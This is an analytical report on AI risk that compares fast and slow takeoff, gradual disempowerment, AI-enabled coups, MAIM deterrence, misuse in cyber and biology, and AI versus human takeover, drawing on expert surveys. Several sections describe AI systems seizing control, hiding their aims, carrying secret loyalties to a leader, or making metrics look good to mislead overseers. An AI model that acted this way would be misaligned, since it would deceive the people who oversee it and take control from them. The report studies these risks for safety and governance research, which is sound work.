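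Both experiments support a premise of the slow-takeoff stories, that a group of AI systems can cause harm that one of them working alone would have avoided. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reaches a similar conclusion from real cases. But neither experiment shows people losing control. The tasks were small, the researchers built conflicts into them, and the agents mostly failed through neglect and poor coordination. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

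The remedies worked because the researchers could appoint a lead or change the rules for the whole group. A company could do the same with its own agents. Paliskara and colleagues warn that this isn't always possible in systems that arise on their own. Governments can set rules for the companies within their borders, but nobody has that authority over rival states.

Other experiments bear on Christiano's fear that many systems could fail together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on the same model reacted to a shared warning in the same way, which left the group worse off. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes 24 runs in which every agent chose the same one of two options. One option could handle six of the nine jobs and the other could handle two, so the agents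 completed six jobs when they could have completed eight. This shows how copies of one model can make the same mistake at once without communicating, though the failure was far smaller than a collapse of automated institutions.

### The case that society would adapt

The main advantage of a slow takeoff is that people can learn from experience, as Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). An AI takeover or a coup might be unstoppable by the time it was obvious, but a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study the problem and use AI to help solve it. Some warnings lead to action, as OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident showed.

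Companies have also begun to look for early signs of disempowerment. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* analyzes a large set of real conversations in which AI might weaken people's ability to form accurate beliefs or act on their own values. It describes AI's influence on users' personal lives as helpful in the vast majority of cases. But studying individual users can't show whether institutions are becoming less responsive to people. For that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking things such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

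Learning from experience works only if people can tell when things are going badly. In Christiano's "whimper" scenario they can't, because AI has learned to make profits, crime figures and surveys look good.

Davidson and Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubt that such a situation could last, because AI would have to be aligned enough not to seize power but misaligned enough to keep misleading people for years. In the discussion beneath Christiano's essay, Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would soon lose almost all control. This is a serious objection to a long, quiet decline, but it doesn't rule out a bad ending. Davidson also suggests that the decline could last if customers preferred AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers,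 because competing companies would keep supplying it. Better alignment methods would then make little difference, since few people would choose to use them.

Another reason for optimism is that people would still own capital. Even if nobody earned wages, these owners would receive the income from AI, and governments could tax it. Davidson therefore expects that if AI is aligned, power will become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by humans altogether. The dozens of people running the leading companies and states could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and such a small group could reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

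But people can legally own something without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. The monarchy is a poor example of losing power without noticing, though, because kings noticed and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed.

People might also resist losing control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but omitting feedback that would slow it, such as protests and strikes. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so they may not all make the same mistakes at the same time. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptic asks what would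 stop politicians from winning elections by promising not to spend resources on AIs while everyone starves.

Resistance seems likely, but it might come too late. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and strikes work because employers need workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks AI could lead to major social conflict, so a society that resisted its decline might still go through a violent period.

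Competition among AI systems could help preserve control. Christiano accepts that it might stop influence-seeking systems from dominating. It would help less if the competing systems ran on similar models and had the same faults. Competition also pushes companies and states to take people out of decisions.

Even perfectly aligned AI might not solve this problem. In a comment beneath *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors considers an arms race in which every side has an AI diplomat loyal to it. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit themselves to threats they couldn't withdraw. The co-author isn't sure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

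Finally, society has adapted to disruptive technologies before, including those of the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones, while AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work. Society would also have much less time to adapt, even in a slow takeoff.

Much of the disagreement is about two assumptions that optimists make. They expect that people will get truthful information from AI about what is happening, and that votes and property rights will remain effective when nobody needs human labour. Researchers can test the first assumption on current systems, but they can't test the second while every economy still needs people. That need also gives people bargaining power they may later lose, so how much safer a slow takeoff would be depends largely on what they do in its early years.

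## Who could misuse powerful AI, and how does speed change their chances?

Company leaders, heads of government and leading states could use the most advanced AI systems to gain power over everyone else. Criminals and terrorists could also misuse AI. They would have weaker systems, but there are far more of them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers both dangers when it discusses whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread the means of destruction. A fast takeoff tends to favour whoever is already ahead, because a small lead can matter much more. A slow takeoff gives more people time to obtain powerful tools, but it also gives defenders time to prepare.

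### How much a lead is worth

If AI progress became ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to thirty months of progress at today's pace. That would be a big lead, given how far METR's time horizon has risen in less than two years.

But a three-month lead may shrink when progress speeds up. Suppose each company speeds up tenfold once its AI can automate its research. The leader gets there first and makes thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches the same point three months later. Both then move at the same speed, and the rival stays three months behind. If the discoveries behind the acceleration are public, however, both companies speed up at the same moment. The leader is then ahead by only three months of work at the old pace, which the rival can get through in nine days.

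| What happens to the pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level | Size of the lead, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 3 months | 3 |
| Each company speeds up tenfold when it automates its own research | 3 months | 30 |
| Both speed up tenfold at the same moment | 9 days | 3 |

The same distinction undid a well-known argument about decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a takeoff that resembled the Industrial Revolution but went 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even then. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At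 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, partly because ideas leaked. England passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets more easily than a whole economy could, and would only need to do so for a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union didn't build its first bomb until four years after the United States did.

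In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind pushing both cars provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Public discoveries are like that wind, so a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress would struggle to stay years ahead during a takeoff. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

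So far, AI companies haven't been able to keep their discoveries to themselves for long. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That is reassuring about released models, but less so about the stronger ones companies keep for internal use. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, which would leave rivals with less to copy.

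Theft could also erase a lead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, so a well-resourced state could probably steal their secrets. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. A thief would still need enough computing power to run the stolen model on a large scale.

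Even a thirty-month lead in AI might not be decisive, because the leader would have to turn it into military or economic power. CNAS argues that this could be slow, expensive or sometimes unworkable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at different times in different fields, and many of its discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing. Hendrycks and Khoja are more worried about a country that could keep inventing weapons faster than anyone else, and think such a country might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They disagree largely about how quickly research turns into working weapons, and the pace of software progress is weak evidence of that.

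### How a few people could take over a country

A company or politician wouldn't need a lead over the whole world to take control of one government. Forethought treats this kind of human takeover as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Its most detailed study, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

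AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't specify which comes first. In some situations, they would follow an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. The leader wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

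It would be hard to write rules that prevented this without making the systems much less useful. In a constitutional crisis, for instance, the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may not have enough information to determine which is right. This route to a coup depends on armies and governments adopting AI widely, which could take years, so the danger would remain in a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would add pressure to deploy the systems before anyone had settled whom they should obey.

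AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. In a deliberate version of the misalignment cycle, the head of an AI company might order its automated researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, until models with that loyalty were running military systems.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. Giving a leading model a secret loyalty would currently take so much technical work that coworkers would probably notice, but automated research would remove many of those coworkers. It could also leave outside auditors relying on much weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, especially in a fast takeoff. But auditors could examine a model's training data and internal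 workings as well as its behaviour, so better AI might make hidden loyalties easier to find.

A small group could also have exclusive access to the best AI, and this route depends most directly on speed. A company whose models pulled far ahead might restrict them to a few executives for security reasons. Those executives could use the models to develop weapons, plan a political campaign or find weaknesses in a constitution, without hiring people who might expose the plan.

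Davidson and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce might be. By 2030, the largest AI company may be able to perform about 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Because the copies wouldn't need to rest, they could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even the lowest figure is about a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide today.

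Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how likely a coup is or how many leaders would attempt one. They think the most plausible plotter would start by seeking much more limited power. All three routes need AI far more capable than today's. Coups have also been rare in stable democracies, but past plotters needed many people's help, so that record is less reassuring if AI makes such help unnecessary.

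Some protections are fairly simple in principle. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also recommend that AI companies check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but even ambitious politicians have a reason to support them, because a rival may hold office next.

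Sharing powerful AI makes a coup harder, but the AI could then leak from more places. A single national project would be easier to guard against thieves, but it would put the most powerful systems under one chain of command. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary.

### Why rivals might strike first

If a government believes a rival's lead is about to become decisive, it may decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. A promise of peaceful intentions wouldn't help much, because the rival could change its mind once nobody could resist it. A fast takeoff makes this worse by leaving less time to check what is happening. If intelligence agencies need two months to confirm a breakthrough, and AI is advancing at ten times today's pace, the rival will make as much progress during the investigation as it would make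 in twenty months today.

According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), either of two rival governments might attack because it expects the other to, even if neither wants a war. A false alarm could start a conflict, and failing to detect a breakthrough could leave a country at its rival's mercy.

The state leading in AI might also attack its rivals. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could tempt a state to go to war over AGI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's report on the same question, finds that war is unlikely, but that an attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth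 and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change. The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe about takeoff speed, and they could start a war because they wrongly expect a fast takeoff.

### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn the temptation to strike first into a form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would know that if it tried to dominate the others through AI, they would sabotage its project. If the threat were convincing, no power would try.

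Under MAIM, countries threaten to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They would say which activities they considered unacceptable and respond in stages, starting with milder measures. They would also share information so that nobody mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance, and build data centres away from cities so that attacking one wouldn't endanger civilians. Location already matters for other reasons, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes decisions about where to build them as strategic as well as commercial.

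Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a way to manage a danger that would exist anyway. Governments already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare for sabotage, so clear warnings and agreed limits could make a sudden attack less likely. The arrangement might also lead to treaties, because a promise to limit AI development is more convincing if other countries can detect and stop a violation. They hope that MAIM will give states a few years to agree on something more stable.

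The first objection is that the threat of sabotage may be impossible to carry out. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide, and on fragile supply chains. Their reply makes limited sabotage plausible, but doesn't show that sabotage could stop a whole national programme for long.

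Deterrence also requires countries to know what their rivals are doing. They can count chips and data centres fairly easily, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025. More spying might help, but a government would struggle to tell whether a foreign agent was monitoring its progress or stealing its secrets.

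It's also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as a warning line. But companies are automating research gradually, and even Anthropic, which publishes figures, can only estimate how much of its research still needs close human supervision. An outsider would struggle to tell when people had stopped playing an important part. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has suggested that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and its rivals haven't tried to find out how destructive that would have to be. But a training run that crosses a line may be harder to notice than an attack on a power grid.

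Another objection is that sabotage may not be much of a punishment. A country whose AI project is destroyed by a rival loses only what it would have lost by giving the project up, so it might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a country to spend heavily on protection and might steer it towards less alarming methods. Those effects could slow a race without stopping it.

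Mazarr fears that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side constantly looking for signs that it must attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it. They are partly right, because rivals could panic even without a doctrine like MAIM. But publicly committing to sabotage could make governments more willing to carry it out and more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

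Mazarr prefers a strategy of restraint and resilience, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and each would protect its own so that a surprise attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, along with preparing defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Under MAIM, however, if a country heavily protected its data centres, its rivals might suspect that it was preparing to race for superintelligence.

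The choice between these strategies depends a lot on takeoff speed. If the transition takes years and different countries lead in different fields, resilience looks sensible because no single breakthrough is likely to be decisive. If a rival could gain overwhelming power within months, a government would need to do more than protect its own data centres. A threat of sabotage would be most justified in this case, but governments would also have the least time to find out whether they needed to carry it out.

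### When more people have powerful tools

Most criminals and terrorists will use AI systems that companies sell to the public, models they can download, or stolen copies, and will never control the best AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that widely available AI with expert skills in hacking or virology would let small groups do harm that once required much more expertise.

A slower takeoff gives the rest of society more time before such tools become common. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years of progress away at the present pace, and open models stay four months behind the best models. Anyone could then download a model with that ability in about 28 months. At ten times the pace, the leading company would reach it in ten or eleven weeks. If open models remained four months behind, the public would have it in a little over six months. If their developers sped up tenfold at the same time,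 the delay would shrink to about 12 days, and the public would have it in less than three months.

In a fast takeoff, open models that stay four months behind by the calendar would be forty months behind in ordinary progress. That gap would give defenders with access to the best AI a large advantage over criminals, but it would also help a company or government seize power. If open models keep up instead, power would be less concentrated, but defenders would have only days between discovering a dangerous ability and facing people who can use it.

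A slow takeoff has risks too, because many people may have dangerous tools for years before better defences arrive. Suppose 10,000 people have such tools and want to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% a year, or 63% over ten years. If defences made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the ten-year chance would fall to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why extra time helps only if people use it to improve defences.

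### Attack and defence in computing and biology

AI can help both attackers and defenders. Whether speed favours one side depends on how much of each side's work happens outside a computer. Chan and colleagues contrast cybersecurity, where both sides may be able to move at the speed of AI, with biology, where defence depends on slow physical work.

In cybersecurity, the same ability that helps an attacker find a weakness can help a developer find and fix it first. Developers can also send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. If defenders have AI as good as the attackers' and use it promptly, faster progress doesn't have to put them at a disadvantage.

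Some defenders will be slower than others. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to repair a program from a week to an hour, but a hospital waits a month to install the update because it has to test its equipment. The hospital is still exposed for about a month, and if attackers have also become faster, it may be in more danger than before. OpenAI showed a similar weakness when it was slow to respond to the first signs of the Hugging Face incident.

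Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI may speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus can copy itself and spread from person to person, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. Suppose designing a vaccine takes one month and making and giving enough doses takes another eleven. If AI made the design instant, the process would still take eleven months. Better AI could also improve manufacturing, but factories and clinics wouldn't speed up as easily as software.

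Attackers face physical limits too, so AI would not speed up every part of an attack. Laboratory work can fail even with expert advice. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccination campaign has to reach many people.

The order in which new abilities arrive could matter as much as how quickly they arrive. Chan and colleagues warn that models able to help with dangerous biology might appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. Better defences might come first if companies and governments worked on them early, and some, such as spare manufacturing capacity and stores of protective equipment, can be prepared without knowing which disease is coming. These preparations would have to start years in advance, so a country that waited for a fast takeoff to begin would probably be too late.

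## Is loss of control or misuse the greater danger?

Whether loss of control or misuse is the greater danger depends mainly on how well alignment goes. Loss of control is the greater danger if the most powerful AI systems pursue their own aims and can take over, because it then hardly matters who was giving them orders. If the systems obey, the danger is misuse by whoever commands them.

When a few people seize power, everyone else loses control too, so this comparison needs narrower terms: an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control, and a human takeover, in which a person or small group seizes it using AI that obeys them. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, notes in *New 80k problem profile* that some researchers find this distinction unhelpful because they see both as forms of power concentration. But the distinction is useful here because better alignment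 would prevent an AI takeover but not a human one.

For today's systems, misuse is the greater danger. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Misuse is already happening. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022, though much of this crime doesn't involve AI. It is harder to say how the two dangers will compare once AI is far more capable.

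### How the ranking depends on alignment

Let a be the chance that the most powerful systems are misaligned and take control. Let m be the chance that, if this doesn't happen, somebody seizes power with systems that obey. The chance of a human takeover is then (1−a)m, and an AI takeover is more likely when:

a > (1−a)m, which is the same as a > m/(1+m)

If m is 0.2, the ranking reverses when a is about 0.17. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure either chance.

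| Chance of AI takeover (a) | Chance of human takeover if m = 0.2 | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 24% |
| 17% | 17% | 33% |
| 35% | 13% | 48% |

Better alignment makes the world safer in this model, but it also makes a human takeover more likely. Cutting a from 35% to 5% lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of a human takeover by six points.

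In a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. Someone with that estimate should consider a human takeover more likely only if they put the chance of one, assuming AI does not take over, above 54%. For someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, the threshold is just over 5%. Neither estimate has much data behind it, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has described people who offer such probabilities as "making a wild guess".

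The ranking also depends on how bad each outcome would be. If a human takeover did a tenth as much harm as an AI takeover, and m were still 0.2, AI takeover would be the greater expected danger whenever a was above 2%. If a human takeover did twice as much harm, a would have to be above 29%.

The model leaves out a lot of misuse, such as a terrorist using a weaker system to cause a catastrophe without taking over anything. It also leaves out wars between rivals and the gradual loss of human influence that could happen without anyone seizing power. It treats the two takeovers as separate events although, as in Kokotajlo's example, people who used AI to seize power might discover that the AI had been using them.

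### How takeoff speed changes both chances

A fast takeoff tends to raise the risk of loss of control because it leaves less time to find and fix faults. Its effect on the risk of misuse depends more on whether one actor pulls ahead. The entries in the table are judgements based on the mechanisms described in earlier sections.

| | One leading actor | Several comparable actors |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | a is high, though the leader could afford to pause. m is at its highest because nobody else can keep up. | a is at its highest because rivals are racing with little time for repairs. m is lower while nobody pulls ahead, but fear of falling behind could start a war. |
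| Slow takeoff | a is at its lowest if the leader uses the time well. m depends on whether others organise before the leader entrenches itself. | a is moderate, and gradual dependence on AI matters more. World domination is hard, but leaders could still seize their own countries. |

Speed alone therefore doesn't determine which danger is greater. In a fast takeoff with one leader, a might be 0.3 and m 0.5, which would make a human takeover slightly more likely than loss of control, at 35%. With several racing rivals, a might be 0.4 and m 0.15, and the chance of a human takeover would be only 9%.

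Forecasters also expect faster progress to increase both kinds of danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If progress is rapid, experts also give about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. When they don't assume rapid progress, they expect the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

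These forecasts compare how capable AI will be by 2030, which isn't quite the same as takeoff speed. They also don't separate catastrophes that people cause on purpose from those caused by misaligned AI, so they don't show which danger rises more.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Tom Davidson argues that people seizing power might be worse than AI seizing it. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note, begins by comparing an average person with an average AI system. Evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness, while developers train AI to be helpful and honest and can monitor its behaviour much more closely than anyone can monitor a person's. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than most people do.

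But an average person or system wouldn't seize power. If an AI system did so, its training must have failed badly, which is a reason to expect its values to be worse than average. Davidson thinks this is only moderate evidence of bad values, because developers might give a system good aims but fail to make it accept human control. The people most likely to seize power also have worse values than average. They may be ruthless, and some may be vengeful or sadistic, traits that seem less likely in AI.

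Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but gives an important reason for doubt. Future systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, and much less on kindness or honesty. If they took over, they might use the future for something that people would consider almost worthless.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replies that Davidson is right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. If alignment is hard, an AI takeover is more likely, and the system that takes over would have worse aims. Another commenter points out that AI systems often learn goals their developers didn't intend. In one case, a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. In a much more capable system, an unintended goal might be so strange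 that people couldn't describe it.

The same commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, since hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. This is the most important objection to Davidson's view. Others reply that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed soldiers and workers, so we can't learn from history how a ruler who needed nobody would behave. But people who survived under even a terrible dictator might eventually change things, which would be impossible after extinction.

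However, an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. Greenblatt also expects the long-term future to be much less good even if people survive but have no power. A human takeover could be very hard to reverse too, because loyal AI could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died.

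AI takeover therefore looks somewhat harder to reverse, but a human ruler may be crueler than an AI one. Davidson's argument is a good reason not to treat human takeover as a minor problem, but it relies on future AI having values similar to those today's systems appear to have.

### The case for putting each danger first

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem. In *Extreme power concentration*, it also places the seizure of power by a few people among the most pressing problems, but says it is very uncertain about the size of the danger and the solutions. The case for putting AI takeover first is that nobody has a reliable way to align AI far smarter than people, and a single failure could be permanent. The alignment problem also affects everyone's plans, since even a would-be dictator needs systems that obey.

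The argument for ranking human takeover above loss of control is that it requires no technical failure. Some people already want more power, and successful alignment would give them more reliable tools for getting it. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces human takeover as a danger that could be about as important as misalignment.

It is also more neglected. A LessWrong post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, names only three organisations working on it, plus some scattered projects. Many more organisations work on alignment. The post's author belongs to one of the three, so this isn't an impartial survey. When few people are working on a problem, one more researcher can make a bigger difference.

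In an online discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one participant claims that preventing AI-enabled coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A critic replies that a human takeover might then be good news, because it could end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A world with a 30% chance of an AI takeover would lose 30% of that value on average, but only 10% if a dictator took over and removed that risk.

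This reply assumes that the dictator would prevent an AI takeover. But the dictator would have relied on AI to seize power, with few people willing or able to check it. If the AI handed over power as instructed, it was probably fairly well aligned, so an AI takeover might not have happened even without the dictator. In that case, the human takeover would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

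### What surveys of experts have found

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible. Three involved misaligned AI: a single system that rapidly takes over, and the two stories in Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The others were deliberate misuse and a war that AI had made worse.

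The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for anything else was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. But for every scenario, at least one person's estimate was 70% or higher, and respondents typically rated their confidence at two on a scale from zero to six. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had become less worried about rapid takeover by a single system. The results were published in 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest.

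The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covers 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk, who answered in February. Of these, 73% wanted the field to do more about AI-enabled human takeover. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more.

The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers also reflect how neglected respondents thought each problem was. They don't mean that respondents considered human takeover the greater danger. One critic complains that the organisers invited many people with similar views and gave them essays promoting work on human takeover. An organiser accepts that the essays may have influenced some people, but thinks many answered before reading them.

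In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the probability of each danger. The experts answered in three rounds during late 2025, and could see each other's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

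| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Misuse ranks slightly higher than loss of control, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, is 15% to 28%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and such a loss is far less serious than a permanent takeover. The five-year horizon also gives more weight to dangers that need less capable AI.

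People's professions seem to influence their answers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), American national security professionals ranked adversaries' misuse of AI as the greatest threat to their country, and 72% put it in their top three. The question's wording probably encouraged them to think about hostile states. The experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026) were especially worried about democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments that should regulate them.

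Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 9.9% of answers to an open-ended question mentioned misuse. One respondent was worried about people using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent system going rogue.

Better evidence could help people agree, though more discussion might not. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from different values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun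 also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. If he is right, a lasting takeover by people using AI would also be less likely.

### How each danger makes the other worse

Fear that a rival will misuse AI can make an AI takeover more likely, because it encourages governments to race and do less safety testing. Companies face a similar pressure. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer who slows down for safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit.

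American national security professionals are aware of this trade-off. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority thought that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or exceeded what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. They would not necessarily support the United States slowing down alone.

Fear of losing control of AI can also help people seize power. After a serious AI accident, a government might take emergency control of the leading companies and keep it. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could allow a government to slow research at every company except one it favours. Even if such rules were sincerely meant to improve safety, they would give one group a large advantage.

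Even efforts to prevent a coup could be abused. In the discussion of the coups report, one commenter imagines leaders responding to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, and perhaps by speeding up the race with China because they fear what Chinese leaders would do with the technology. The commenter offers this cynical outcome as a possibility to consider, not as a prediction.

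Davidson and colleagues point out that inspecting models for hidden loyalties, monitoring what AI does and protecting its training from tampering could help against both human plotters and misaligned systems. Deciding who should develop the most powerful AI is harder.

### One central project or many?

Putting AI development into a single project could make an AI takeover less likely, because a project with no domestic rivals could delay a dangerous model without losing customers or investors. But centralising would also make a human takeover easier, which is why the coups report advises against it. Nor would it necessarily end the race between countries, since other countries might see a national project as a bid for military dominance and speed up their own work.

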